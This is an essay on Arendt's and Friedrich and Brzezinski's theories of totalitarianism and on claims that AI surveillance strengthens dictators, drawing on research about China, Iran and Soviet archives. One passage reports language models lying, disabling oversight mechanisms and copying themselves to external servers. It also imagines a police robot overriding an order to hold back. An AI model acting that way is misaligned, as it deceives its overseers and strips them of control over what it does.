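# Classic Theories of Totalitarianism and AI-Enabled Surveillance and Control

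## Arendt's account: terror, ideology and the secret police

Totalitarianism is rule that aims to control and remake a whole society and the people in it. Political theorists distinguish it from tyranny and authoritarianism. Tyranny is the oldest of the three terms, and since Plato it has meant lawless rule by one person who uses power in his own interest and keeps it through fear. An authoritarian regime, in modern usage, prevents free competition for power but leaves much of private and social life alone as long as nobody challenges it, as when a junta jails its critics and takes little interest in everyone else. Italian anti-Fascists coined the word "totalitarian" in the 1920s, and by mid-century scholars were using it for what they saw as new in the rule of Hitler and Stalin.

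The classic theorists disagreed about what defines totalitarianism. Hannah Arendt, a German Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that it is terror that continues after a regime has run out of opponents. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski defined totalitarianism in 1956 by six linked features. Interest in the subject has returned with AI surveillance, in which governments use software to recognise faces, read messages and link records, and so watch more people than their officials could alone. Some writers argue that such software removes practical limits that held earlier dictators back. Their claim is about what rulers can do, and whether the result would be totalitarian depends on the definition. Very few governments have ever been totalitarian in Arendt's sense.

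Arendt counted two regimes as totalitarian, Nazi Germany after 1938 and the Soviet Union under Stalin from 1930. She considered a one-party dictatorship "total" only in a negative sense. The ruling party tolerates no rival party or free political opinion and fills every office with its own members, but the army and the civil service go on working much as before.

Arendt develops her theory of what set the two regimes apart from others in Chapters 12 and 13. Chapter 12 describes the secret police and the camps. Chapter 13 was not in the 1951 edition. Arendt published it as an article in 1953 and added it to the 1958 edition, replacing the "Concluding Remarks", which she had come to find inconclusive. Much of what readers now take to be the 1951 argument therefore dates from a few years later.

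### Law, terror and total domination

The later chapter, *Ideology and Terror*, begins with law. In the older view, positive law, the law that a state lays down, translated something permanent, such as natural law or the commands of God, into rules of right and wrong for individuals. These rules gave people fixed limits within which to act. Arendt argues that the regimes of Hitler and Stalin instead saw the source of law as moving. The Nazis understood Nature as a struggle of races, and the Bolsheviks understood History as a struggle of classes. Both believed that the struggle had a direction and that government existed to speed it up. She calls this a law of movement. Under it, individual conduct is irrelevant, because what matters is whether a person belongs to a race or class with a future.

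Unlike a lawless tyranny, a totalitarian regime claims to obey a higher law, and to do so more strictly than any government before it. Stalin made this claim while ignoring his own constitution of 1936, and the Nazis made it without bothering to repeal the democratic constitution they had inherited. The killing also has no natural end. If the law is that Nature eliminates the unfit, the regime must keep finding new kinds of unfit people or the movement stops. Arendt thought this would be true even of a regime that had conquered the whole world.

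In Arendt's account, terror replaces positive law and carries out the sentence that Nature or History has supposedly passed. Against the common-sense view of political violence, she argued that terror "becomes total when it becomes independent of all opposition". A tyrant can relax once he has terrorised his opponents into giving up, but in the Soviet Union and Germany the worst terror came after organised resistance had ended, which she dated to about 1930 and about 1935 respectively. Because total terror also strikes the innocent, fear no longer helps people stay safe. They can avoid trouble under a tyrant by keeping quiet, but under total terror no behaviour is safe, and even sincere supporters of the regime are at risk.

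All this serves total domination, Arendt's name for the attempt to eliminate people's spontaneity, by which she meant their power to begin something that nobody could have predicted from their circumstances. Each birth brings that power into the world again, so a movement that claims to know the future has to treat it as an obstacle. She regarded the concentration camps as laboratories for removing it, and she described three steps. The regime first destroys the "juridical person" by placing whole groups outside the law and sending people to camps for nothing they have done. It then attacks the moral person by making death anonymous, so that martyrdom is pointless, and by forcing prisoners to make choices that conscience cannot settle. Arendt cites a Greek mother whom the Nazis told to choose which of her three children they should kill. Finally, the cattle cars, shaved heads and carefully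 measured torture wear away individuality until the prisoner only reacts. She compared the result to Pavlov's dog, trained to respond to a bell. She thought rulers could produce such people only imperfectly outside the camps.

### Ideology and loneliness

Terror removes people but gives those who remain no guidance. The eighteenth-century theorist Montesquieu held that every form of government needs a principle that moves its citizens to act: honour in a monarchy, virtue in a republic, fear in a tyranny. Under total terror, fear no longer helps anyone decide what to do, and Arendt identified ideology as its substitute.

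*Ideology and Terror* uses "ideology" narrowly, to mean an explanation of all history, past and future, deduced from a single premise. Experience cannot correct it, because its adherents believe they already know the hidden meaning of whatever happens. Arendt thought Hitler and Stalin added no new ideas to racism and communism but took the deductions literally. By this logic, if some classes are dying, their members have to die, and anyone who accepts the premise but recoils from the conclusion is a fool or a coward. Arendt also gives the example of the Bolsheviks' claim that only their system could have built a marvel like the underground railway. Anyone who knows about the Paris metro is then a suspect, and a consistent Bolshevik should eventually destroy the metro.

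The same logic prepares a person to kill or to be killed. Arendt reconstructs the argument that interrogators put to old Communists during Stalin's purges. You agree that the Party is always right about history, and the Party has determined that certain crimes are due to be committed now. So either you committed them or the Party needs you to play the criminal. If you refuse, you contradict everything you have lived for.

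This plausibly explains why loyal Communists confessed, but it applies to fewer of the victims than Arendt supposed. In *The Great Terror* (2002), a chapter on the Soviet secret police based largely on its archives, Jansen and Petrov found that Party members made up less than a tenth of the people whom the police arrested or condemned in 1937 and 1938. Interrogators commonly got confessions by beating prisoners, and senior officers then edited the transcripts, so the police did not have to persuade ordinary prisoners to confess.

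Arendt also asked why so many people were available for such a system, and she distinguished isolation from loneliness to explain it. People are isolated when nobody will act together with them, and lonely when they feel that all human company has deserted them, which can happen even in a crowd. Every tyrant isolates his subjects, because people who cannot act together have no power, but he leaves them their work, their families and their thoughts. Totalitarian rulers destroy private life too. They could do so, she argued, because industrial change, unemployment and the collapse of old institutions had already left masses of people feeling that they had no place in the world. People in that condition can no longer check their judgement against other people's. They have only logic to rely on, since two and two make four even for a person entirely alone, and an ideology offers them a great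 deal of it. Arendt therefore saw the ideal subject of totalitarian rule as a person who can no longer tell fact from fiction, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist.

### From suspects to people chosen at random

The change from tyranny to total terror is clearest in whom the secret police arrest. Arendt describes three stages. In the first, the police hunt real opponents, much as they would under any dictator. Meanwhile, the regime enrols the population in its organisations and encourages people to spy on one another, so a neighbour may already be more dangerous than a policeman.

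In the second stage the police turn to the objective enemy, a person persecuted for belonging to a category, regardless of what he or she has done or thought. Arendt likens such people to carriers of a disease. The Jews in Germany and the descendants of the old ruling classes in Russia were enemies by definition. New categories replace old ones. When the Nazis foresaw the end of the extermination of the Jews, they took the first steps towards liquidating the Poles. Stalin's police targeted the former ruling classes, then the kulaks (peasants whom the regime classed as rich), then Russians of Polish origin, and during the war the Tatars and the Volga Germans.

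This changes police work. Older secret services planted agents to provoke suspects into revealing themselves, and their private knowledge gave them some power over ministers. Officers who arrest by category don't need to provoke anyone and have little to detect. Their job is to be available when the leader names the next group. The archives support Arendt on this point. The NKVD, as the Soviet secret police was then called, followed Stalin's orders closely during the terror, and Jansen and Petrov reject the idea that it had escaped the Party's control.

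The authorities drop even the objective enemy and choose victims at random only in the third stage, which Arendt calls fully totalitarian. Her German example is weak because she points to the mentally ill and to a planned health law aimed at people with lung and heart disease, and selecting people by illness is not random. The claim rests mainly on the Soviet Union, where she believed the government had ordered local police to arrest a fixed share of the population. She took the figures from a 1949 press report, which relied on a former Soviet professor who had seen NKVD papers from the North Caucasus. According to the report, the share in June 1937 averaged about 3 per cent nationally and reached 5 per cent in the least loyal areas.

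The quotas were real, though they took a different form. Order No. 00447, which the NKVD chief Nikolai Ezhov issued at the end of July 1937, set absolute numbers of people to shoot and to imprison in each region. The order, reprinted as *Mass Repressions* (Ezhov 1937), specified 5,000 executions and 30,000 imprisonments for the Moscow region. Jansen and Petrov put the original total at 268,950. Regional chiefs asked for higher quotas, Moscow encouraged them, and by November 1938 the three-man tribunals under the order had condemned 767,397 people, 386,798 of them to death. Omsk province was initially allotted 1,000 executions and had passed more than 11,000 death sentences by December.

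Arendt's source was right about the practice, but its figure of 3 per cent was about three times too high. In a country of about 162 million people, 3 per cent would have meant nearly five million arrests. The Soviet interior ministry counted 1,575,259 arrests for 1937 and 1938 together, or roughly 1 per cent of the population, a count that Jansen and Petrov consider slightly incomplete.

Whether the victims were random is harder to settle. The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* attributes the vast majority of arrests to regional quotas. Jansen and Petrov's totals suggest closer to half, because a parallel set of "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Finns and others had no quotas. Those operations, which ended in 247,157 death sentences, are nearly a pure case of the objective enemy. Even Order No. 00447 specified its targets (former kulaks, priests, members of banned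 parties, criminals), and local officers had registered many of them beforehand. Selection became random when officers needed more people than their lists contained. Ezhov told his regional chiefs that shooting an extra thousand people would not matter much, and a police official in Saratov later testified that his superior wanted cases against everyone they had picked up, including people who had committed no particular crime. Most of what happened in 1937 therefore fits Arendt's second stage, with some signs of the third.

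### Two police dreams

Once the police stop looking for guilty people, they need a different kind of knowledge, which Arendt describes in a short passage about two police dreams. The old dream is to find out what people think. She regarded the lie detector as its latest product, but thought the machine showed only whether its subject was nervous or cold-blooded. Nobody can know another person's heart beyond doubt, and the attempt has led to torture since time immemorial. The only merit she saw in the old dream was that "it asked for the impossible".

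Arendt describes a modern police dream that starts from a filing system that the Okhrana, the Tsarist secret police, reportedly invented. Each suspect had a large card with his name in a red circle in the middle. Smaller red circles stood for his political friends, green circles for his nonpolitical acquaintances, and brown circles for people his friends knew but he had never met. Lines between the circles showed who knew whom. Arendt remarked that the only limit to the method is the size of the card. In theory, one enormous sheet could map the relationships of an entire population, and a policeman could look at it on his office wall and see at once who is connected with whom, and how intimately. She called this dream "not unrealizable", though it might be technically difficult. Databases that link people through their calls, journeys and relatives are its obvious present-day counterpart.

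The map contains nothing about anyone's opinions. That would be a serious defect for the old kind of secret police, but a regime that selects its victims by category doesn't need to know what they think. Arendt used the map to explain how a state could make people vanish as if they had never lived, and she did not think its main purpose was to catch conspirators. A murderer leaves a corpse and cannot erase the memories of those who loved the victim, but police who know every relationship can find the people who remember the victim and deal with them. She mentions an SS camp commandant who told a Frenchwoman that her husband had died in a German camp. His slip led to a flood of instructions to all commandants never to give out such information again.

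Arendt believed that the NKVD had come "uncomfortably close" to the ideal, with a secret dossier on every inhabitant that listed friends, relations and chance acquaintances. She thought the police questioned prisoners so closely to learn these connections, having already decided on the crimes. She cautioned that this depended on trusting the reports of arrested NKVD agents. The archives only partly support her account. On 2 July 1937 Stalin asked the regions to register returned kulaks and criminals, and eight days later Moscow province reported 41,305 names. That speed suggests the police had good files on groups already under suspicion, but it does not show that they had files on everybody, let alone a record of who knew whom.

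### The uneven fit with the Soviet Union

The most persistent criticism of Arendt's theory is that she built it on Nazi Germany and then stretched it to cover Stalin. Margaret Canovan, a political theorist who defends much of the account, concedes this imbalance in her chapter of Villa's *The Cambridge Companion to Hannah Arendt* (2000). Arendt devoted two thirds of her book to antisemitism and European imperialism, which help explain the Nazis, who could draw on colonial racism and violence, but explain little about Stalin. Russian political tradition, Leninist doctrine, the civil war and his own paranoia matter far more in his case.

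The archives also cast doubt on Arendt's account of Stalin's motives. She held that total terror had outlived any useful purpose, and she treated his talk of a war threat as a device for keeping old Bolsheviks in line. Jansen and Petrov conclude that he did expect war from 1937 on and wanted to destroy a "fifth column" of potential traitors in advance. He was also concerned about the December 1937 elections, because the new constitution had given former kulaks and priests the vote. The fifth column was largely imaginary, but a ruler who kills people because he fears what they may do in a war has a recognisable purpose, which makes Stalin more like earlier tyrants than Arendt allowed.

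Canovan answers the first objection by denying that Arendt was looking for common causes. On her reading, which she admits is partly conjecture, totalitarianism is a set of grooves into which people slide when they believe that everything is possible and the institutions that would have restrained them have collapsed. Hitler and Stalin could therefore have become totalitarian for different reasons. Arendt's own wording supports this reading. Arendt wrote that totalitarian states strive to make human beings superfluous "constantly, though never with complete success", and that terror could not be fully realised until one regime ruled the earth. If she was describing a tendency, we should expect mixed motives and arrests that followed a list from a government that had become only partly totalitarian.

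This defence makes her theory difficult to refute, because it describes a tendency that no regime ever completes. Her theory does imply, however, that terror should spread and not subside once the opposition is gone. The Soviet record is mixed. Terror spread enormously in 1937, years after Stalin had defeated his rivals, but the mass operations ended in November 1938. Arendt could reply that the deportation of whole nationalities followed within a few years.

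## Friedrich and Brzezinski's six-point definition

Arendt regarded terror as the essence of totalitarian rule. Friedrich, a German-born professor at Harvard, and his student Brzezinski made it one of six features. Their book *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956) describes how totalitarian regimes work and says little about what causes them. It also covers more countries than Arendt's account, counting Fascist Italy, communist Eastern Europe and Mao's China as totalitarian alongside Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Wielomski (2021), in *Istota totalitaryzmu. Wokół teorii Zbigniewa Brzezińskiego i Carla Friedricha*, points out that Friedrich and Brzezinski knew rather little about Italy and China and based their main claims on the German and Soviet cases.

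### The six features

Friedrich first presented the list, then with five features, at a conference in Boston in March 1953, and included it in the proceedings he edited, *Totalitarianism* (1954). Brzezinski, who was secretary to the conference, afterwards persuaded him to add control of the economy, according to Bäcker and Rak (2021), in *Challenging the theoretical framework of the totalitarian syndrome*. In the fuller wording of the 1965 edition, the features are:

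1. **An elaborate ideology.** An official doctrine covers every important part of human life, and everyone has to go along with it at least passively. It rejects existing society and promises a perfect final state of mankind.
2. **A single mass party, typically led by one man, the dictator.** Up to a tenth of the population belongs to it, including a hard core of unquestioning believers. The party stands above the government bureaucracy or merges with it.
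3. **A system of terror, physical or psychic.** The party and the secret police direct it against demonstrable enemies and also against groups they pick more or less arbitrarily. They make systematic use of modern science, especially psychology.
4. **Near-complete control of mass communication.** The party and the government control the press, radio, film and every other effective means of reaching the public.
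5. **Near-complete control of weapons.** The party and the government have the same hold over all the means of armed combat.
6. **Central control and direction of the entire economy.** Officials coordinate formerly independent firms and most other associations.

Friedrich and Brzezinski called the ideology "chiliastic", a term that refers to the Christian belief in a thousand-year reign of Christ at the end of history. The promised end was a world without capitalism for communists and an empire of the pure race for the Nazis. Friedrich thought totalitarian ideologies were perversions of ordinary party platforms, which criticise existing conditions in a limited way.

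The economic feature requires the state to direct the economy, but not necessarily to own it. Friedrich and Brzezinski could therefore group the Soviet Union, which had taken over private firms, with Nazi Germany, which left most property in private hands except for what it seized from its enemies.

Their description of terror is close to Arendt's idea of the objective enemy, since the police also attack people who have done nothing against the regime. But they thought there were still "islands of separateness", such as the churches, where a person could keep some distance from the regime's demands. They also gave the secret police less importance than Arendt did. At the 1953 conference, the political scientist Harold Lasswell proposed adding the ascendancy of the secret police over the army as a further feature, and Arendt supported him. Friedrich called the suggestion unacceptable, as Turner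 (2023) recounts in *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"*.

### Why all six must occur together

Friedrich and Brzezinski called the list a syndrome, a medical term for symptoms that appear together. A regime must have all six features to be totalitarian, however extreme any one of them is. A junta that censors every newspaper and murders thousands of people does not qualify if it has no doctrine of a perfect society and does not control the economy. Friedrich and Brzezinski classed Franco's Spain as authoritarian rather than totalitarian.

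This rule answers the objection that other regimes have had some of the same features. Friedrich admitted that Caesar had a terroristic secret police and that the Church had an ideology. He and Brzezinski also knew that many other states, including Great Britain, control the weapons on their territory. They thought the combination was new in the twentieth century.

Friedrich and Brzezinski argued that the combination of six features had been impossible earlier because much of it depends on modern technology. They called two of the features, the control of communications and the control of weapons, "technologically conditioned". Before mass newspapers, radio and film, a ruler had no mass media to monopolise. Friedrich thought that advances in military technology had themselves produced the monopoly on weapons. Once armies had weapons that no private citizen could match, a right to bear arms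 meant little in practice. They saw a technological side to four of the six features in all, and they understood technology broadly enough to include the use of scientific psychology in terror.

Friedrich defined totalitarian dictatorship in the 1965 edition as "an autocracy based upon modern technology and mass legitimation". Mass legitimation means that the rulers claim to act for the people and need the people's visible support. Eighteenth-century absolute monarchs governed through an aristocracy and needed no such support. They also lacked the media, archives and police surveillance that let a modern dictatorship reach each person separately. In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (1969), a chapter reprinted from their book, Friedrich and Brzezinski call this form of rule "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society".

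On this argument, technology is necessary for totalitarian rule but does not produce it. Britain and the United States also had radio stations and tanks, but they did not become totalitarian.

Friedrich nevertheless thought totalitarian states were closer to other modern states than most Americans supposed. He described their features as "logical exaggerations" of the technological state in which everyone now lived. Turner traces this view to Friedrich's own politics. In 1930 Friedrich had defended the German president's use of emergency powers, and he believed that modern government needed expert officials with wide discretion, whom parliaments and courts could do little to supervise. He had spent years dismissing liberal ideas about constitutions and consent, so he could hardly define totalitarianism by their absence, and his list does not mention rights, consent or the rule of law. Turner's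 explanation does not show that the list is wrong, but the omission distinguishes it from Arendt's theory, which starts from what totalitarian regimes do to law.

### Objections to the syndrome

The historian Carl Schorske, who reviewed the book in 1958, thought Friedrich and Brzezinski had chosen their facts well but then made them fit a fixed model. His example was Italy, which the book treated as totalitarian even though the army remained independent of the Fascist party, so the party had no monopoly of weapons. Wielomski adds that the monarchy and the Catholic Church also kept their independence, which made it possible to overthrow Mussolini in 1943. Friedrich and Brzezinski acknowledged that Italy was a borderline case. But a rule that requires all six features leaves little room for borderline cases, so either Italy was not totalitarian or they were applying a looser rule than the one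 they had stated.

Schorske also complained that a list of institutions cannot explain how a regime changes. Friedrich and Brzezinski held that totalitarian regimes tend to become more and more totalitarian, but nothing in the six features explains why. Burrowes notes in *Totalitarianism* (1969), a review of the revised edition, that Friedrich had rejected the claim as untenable by 1965. Bäcker and Rak take Schorske to be recommending the method of the sociologist Max Weber, who compared real cases with a deliberately simplified pure type. Scholars could then ask how totalitarian Italy was without first deciding whether it belonged in the category.

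Leonard Schapiro, a historian of Russia at the London School of Economics, wanted to abandon the syndrome altogether. In a 1972 book he argued that it omitted two essential things, a theory of world domination and the constant effort to keep the population mobilised. He thought control of weapons did not belong on the list, because every government that wants to stay in power controls the means of coercion. He also thought modern technology had changed only the degree of control over the masses.

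The syndrome rule helps with the question of weapons, since a feature can be common to many states as long as the combination is not. It helps less with technology. Friedrich called the features exaggerations of the modern state, which came close to conceding that the differences were of degree. He could still have replied that a large enough difference of degree amounts to a new kind of regime. A ruler who speaks in every home each evening has a different relation to his subjects from one who sends a proclamation to each town. But anyone who argues this way has to say how large the difference must be.

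Friedrich and Brzezinski never set a threshold for meeting a feature, and Bäcker and Rak make this central to their criticism. A strict reading of "a single mass party" excludes a country where the dictator keeps several obedient parties for show, while a loose reading includes any authoritarian party that has driven the opposition out of parliament. Even the ideology feature, taken literally, might fit some varieties of liberalism or Christian Democracy. Bäcker and Rak conclude that the only thing all six features share is being the opposite of American institutions. They grant that the list taught Americans how different other societies could be, but they consider it useless for classifying regimes.

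Some of this criticism is misplaced. Friedrich and Brzezinski never claimed that a media monopoly was enough to make a state totalitarian, for instance, so Bäcker and Rak's objection that many authoritarian states monopolise the media does not refute the definition. But the lack of thresholds is a serious fault, and requiring all six features makes it worse, because doubt about any one of them puts the whole classification in doubt. Without thresholds, political convenience could also influence which states counted as totalitarian. Wielomski observes that the theory classed Stalin's Russia with Hitler's Germany just when the Soviet Union had become America's enemy, but excluded Franco's Spain, by then an American ally.

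### How Friedrich gave up terror

After Stalin died in 1953, his successors governed with much less terror. In 1956, Friedrich and Brzezinski had thought that police terror might decline once people had made conformity a habit and a new generation had grown up believing the doctrine. Friedrich, who revised the 1965 edition by himself, kept terror on the list but made consensus a major theme of the book. When it became clear that the communist regimes of the 1960s had given up terror as a method, he dropped it from his definition. Turner quotes the scholar Achim Siegel, who points out that a definition with fewer conditions covers more regimes.

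The change kept the Soviet Union in the category. Under the original rule, a regime that had lost any of the six features was no longer totalitarian. Friedrich could have concluded this about the Soviet Union, but he instead removed terror, which Arendt considered essential, so he and Arendt were no longer describing the same thing. Bäcker and Rak reject Friedrich's list but agree with his later position on terror. They hold that a regime needs terror to destroy its enemies and break up natural social groups while it is establishing itself, but can remain totalitarian without it once it is stable.

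The choice of definition matters for any government that watches people so closely that it seldom needs to arrest them. If it had the other five features, it might fail the 1956 definition for lack of terror but still meet the later one. Brzezinski was already using the idea of totalitarianism less. Burrowes notes that the word plays no part in the comparison of American and Soviet politics that Brzezinski wrote with Samuel Huntington in the early 1960s.

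### Brzezinski on surveillance technology

Surveillance is not one of the six features. In the 1956 theory, it is mainly something the secret police do in the course of terror, so a government could watch everyone and still lack most of the six features. Brzezinski returned to the subject twice in later life and did not treat surveillance as totalitarian in itself either time.

In the 1960s Brzezinski came to believe that the world's only real revolution was under way in the United States, the first society to enter the age of computer automation. Vaughan describes this argument in *Between Two Ages*, an article named after Brzezinski's 1970 book. In the book Brzezinski warned that the same technology might threaten American democracy. He feared that a more controlled society would gradually emerge under an elite whose claim to power was based on its scientific knowledge. This elite would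 have no attachment to liberal values and would use the latest techniques to influence people's behavior and keep them under close surveillance. Scientific progress would continue and strengthen the elite's position.

He also described how this might happen. A large party would come to dominate politics by promising both stability and innovation. Smaller, more doctrinaire parties would survive, and the elite would use them to gauge public feeling and collect new ideas. A lasting social crisis, a charismatic leader and the use of the mass media to win public confidence would then transform the country piece by piece. Brzezinski thought the doctrinaire left might be tempted to accept more control for the sake of progress, while conservatives, worried about disorder and fascinated by gadgets, might be tempted to see control as the only remedy for unrest. He presented this as one of several possible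 futures.

The society he imagined would not meet the definition he had helped write. Its dominant party is not the only one, and the scenario includes neither terror nor a doctrine about the final state of mankind.

Forty years later a journalist asked Brzezinski whether cameras and wiretapping made a new, electronic totalitarianism more likely. His emailed answers appeared in 2010 in io9's *Will totalitarianism make a comeback?* He said that totalitarianism might return if fanatics took up a new doctrine of total change, and that such a regime would benefit from the technology. Total control alone did not make a regime totalitarian, in his view; it also had to attempt to change society "according to a dogmatic blueprint". He saw no serious political group with such a doctrine at the time and would not predict whether one would appear. The interviewer also asked whether anonymous online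 communication would make it impossible to suppress dissent as thoroughly as the Soviet Union had. Brzezinski thought that it made isolating a country harder, but that a truly fanatical regime with the most advanced technology could probably do so for a while.

These answers give ideology more weight than it had in 1956, when it was one of six necessary features. Brzezinski did not say whether the other five were still required. But by his 2010 standard, the controlled America he described in his earlier book would be totalitarian only if its scientific elite had a blueprint for remaking society, no matter how closely that elite watched the population.

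## The argument that AI removes the limits on a dictator's control

Brzezinski thought in 2010 that surveillance technology would help a fanatical regime, but he did not explain how. Two later essays offer explanations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could make dictatorships more efficient than democracies. Steven Feldstein, a political scientist who had worked at the US State Department, argues in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) that AI lets autocrats repress people at lower cost and with less risk from their own security forces. He focuses on digital repression, the use of digital technology to watch, coerce or manipulate people in order to deter challenges to a government.

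Neither essay cites Arendt or Friedrich and Brzezinski. Harari writes about "digital dictatorships" and Feldstein about authoritarian and illiberal regimes, so neither tries to show that the result would be totalitarian. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems from the United States to China, cites both theories, but it uses them to describe authoritarian practices in general, such as central control of information and the exclusion of groups from legal protection.

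The argument that AI would strengthen a dictator's control rests on four claims: watching everyone would become cheap, rulers would no longer need human enforcers, centralized decisions would become better than decentralized ones, and the resulting control would last. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a ruler could gain cheap surveillance and still manage the economy badly.

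### Watching everyone becomes cheap

Feldstein first argues that AI reduces a dictator's need for labour. A ruler who relies on force has to pay for police and soldiers, and the cost rises over time. Software can do much of the watching without the limits of human attention. If citizens know that it reads their messages and reports dissent, many will conform without being arrested. Feldstein contrasts this with the Stasi, the East German secret police, whose informants made up 1 per cent of the population.

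Harari's example is the West Bank, where he says software analysing calls, posts and camera footage lets surprisingly few Israeli soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. He also reports that in October 2017 Facebook's translation software mistranslated a labourer's "good morning" as "hurt them", and that Israeli forces arrested the man before discovering the error.

China has gone furthest with AI surveillance. It has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, according to Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025). Police can use language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie, and AI also suggests where to send patrols. The authorities have begun to combine data across provinces, in one region of 109 million people around Beijing and another of 174 million around Shanghai.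 In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system, first in Yichang and Wuyishan, that can carry out decisions as well as recommend them.

People still set the goals of that system and approve its crucial decisions. Hangzhou has a humanoid police robot, but Chinese police robots are only allowed to identify suspicious behaviour, not to arrest anyone. Weber's most alarming scenes, such as a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes a dissident to the police station, are predictions.

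Measuring whether such systems prevent protest is difficult because police buy more of them where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of more than 9,000 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition. They found that after unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, police there bought more of the technology in the following quarter. To separate the technology's effect on unrest from this buying pattern, they identified which weather conditions made unrest more likely and tested whether those conditions had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition.

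An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in past police purchases of AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the cut was about half. AI bought by other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result reflects the police systems themselves and not merely better-run local governments. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the estimate of a quarter is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest version and concerns unrest that depends on the weather. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

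Their findings also support Feldstein's argument about labour. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

The political scientist Minxin Pei doubts that technology is the basis of China's surveillance system. Discussing his book *The Sentinel State* with the China Leadership Monitor, he called labour and organisation the system's backbone. He estimates that ordinary informants, most of them unpaid, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people. Feldstein gives about the same share for the Stasi, so AI has not yet removed China's need for informants. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. Even in Xinjiang, Feldstein's main example of AI repression, the state deployed tens of thousands of security agents.

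China has far fewer professional secret police relative to its population than East Germany had. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), its main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 officers, whereas matching the Stasi's ratio of officers to population would require 8.4 million. But Pei attributes much of the difference to the Communist Party, which can make universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies monitor people. Other governments can buy Chinese cameras, but they don't get a party that can do this. Weber accepts that intimidation still works best when a person knocks on the door, though he expects robots to do more of this work. AI seems to reduce the number of officers a police force needs to add, without replacing the millions of people who inform for it.

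Software is also much better at recognising a known person than at finding an unknown dissident. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, base their main objection on this difference. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the government and that software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. In a country of 1.4 billion, it would catch almost all of the 140,000 real threats, but it would also flag about 14 million harmless people. Only about one in a hundred of the people flagged would be a threat. If officials made the software less sensitive, it would flag fewer harmless people but miss more real threats.

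Pei estimates that China's two main watch lists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. He thinks the surveillance system could become overwhelmed if another 1 per cent of the population, about 14 million people, turned to protest or other anti-government activity. Fourteen million false alarms would flag as many people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they argue that better AI cannot solve the problem of false alarms. With 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same search would flag about 140,000 innocent people, roughly one for each real threat. That accuracy would be hard to achieve, because people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. But false alarms restrain only rulers who mind punishing the innocent, and the NKVD's quotas of 1937 show that some do not.

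### Enforcers become dispensable

Security forces strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem because the people a ruler hires to carry out his orders have their own interests and may turn against him. Feldstein argues that AI reduces the danger because a ruler who automates surveillance needs fewer agents. Harari goes further and predicts that AI "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel".

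Feldstein's own figures only partly support this claim. Coups accounted for 48.6 per cent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but for only 13 per cent between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and election defeats were the most common causes. He infers that dictators now have more to fear from the public than from insiders. This is a good reason to invest in watching the public but a weaker one to replace the security forces, since coups had become less important for reasons that mostly predate AI policing.

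The figures may also understate how much soldiers' loyalty matters. They show how rulers lost power but don't measure how likely any ruler was to lose it, and popular revolts often succeed because troops refuse to fire. Pei thinks only insiders pose a plausible threat to China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Iran shows how much a government may still depend on armed men. After the protests that began in 2022, the Iranian government installed AI cameras to detect women breaking the head-covering law. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras did not stop women from defying the law or millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Governments have long used foreign fighters to address the principal-agent problem, because these fighters have fewer ties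 to the protesters.

Harari's prediction about obedience has not held up well either. Weber notes that by 2025 some language models had lied, disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them or moved to external servers. He regards rogue AI as a new weakness of the Chinese state. A patrol robot that learns from experience might come to treat an officer's order to hold back as an obstacle to efficiency and ignore it. The robot is hypothetical, but a ruler can no longer assume that a more capable system will be more obedient.

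Disobedient AI could make a dictator less secure without making anyone else safer. A soldier who refuses to shoot protects the people in front of him, but a machine could disobey by continuing to chase people after it was ordered to stop.

Automation also gives more power to the people who build and run the machines. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, of which 1,095 had at least one public security contract. The Chinese state has ways to control such businesses. Beraja and colleagues write that Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, spent months in detention after angering the party. A government with less power over its suppliers would find them harder to control. Inside the state, Pei argues, Chinese leaders maintain several rival security agencies to avoid depending on any one of them. If a few officials ran a single national system,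 they would have the kind of power this arrangement is meant to prevent.

### Central decisions become better than dispersed ones

Harari's most ambitious claim is that AI could make dictatorships better at running a country. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. In the twentieth century, nobody at the centre of a dictatorship could process all the information fast enough, and Harari considers this one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

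AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place, and it generally works better with more data. Harari argues that concentrating information, which was the main handicap of earlier dictatorships, could therefore become a dictatorship's main strength. In his view, a government that ignored privacy and put all the information about a billion people into one database would get much better algorithms than one with partial information about a million. If it also ordered everyone to hand over their DNA and medical records, it would gain an immense advantage in medical research.

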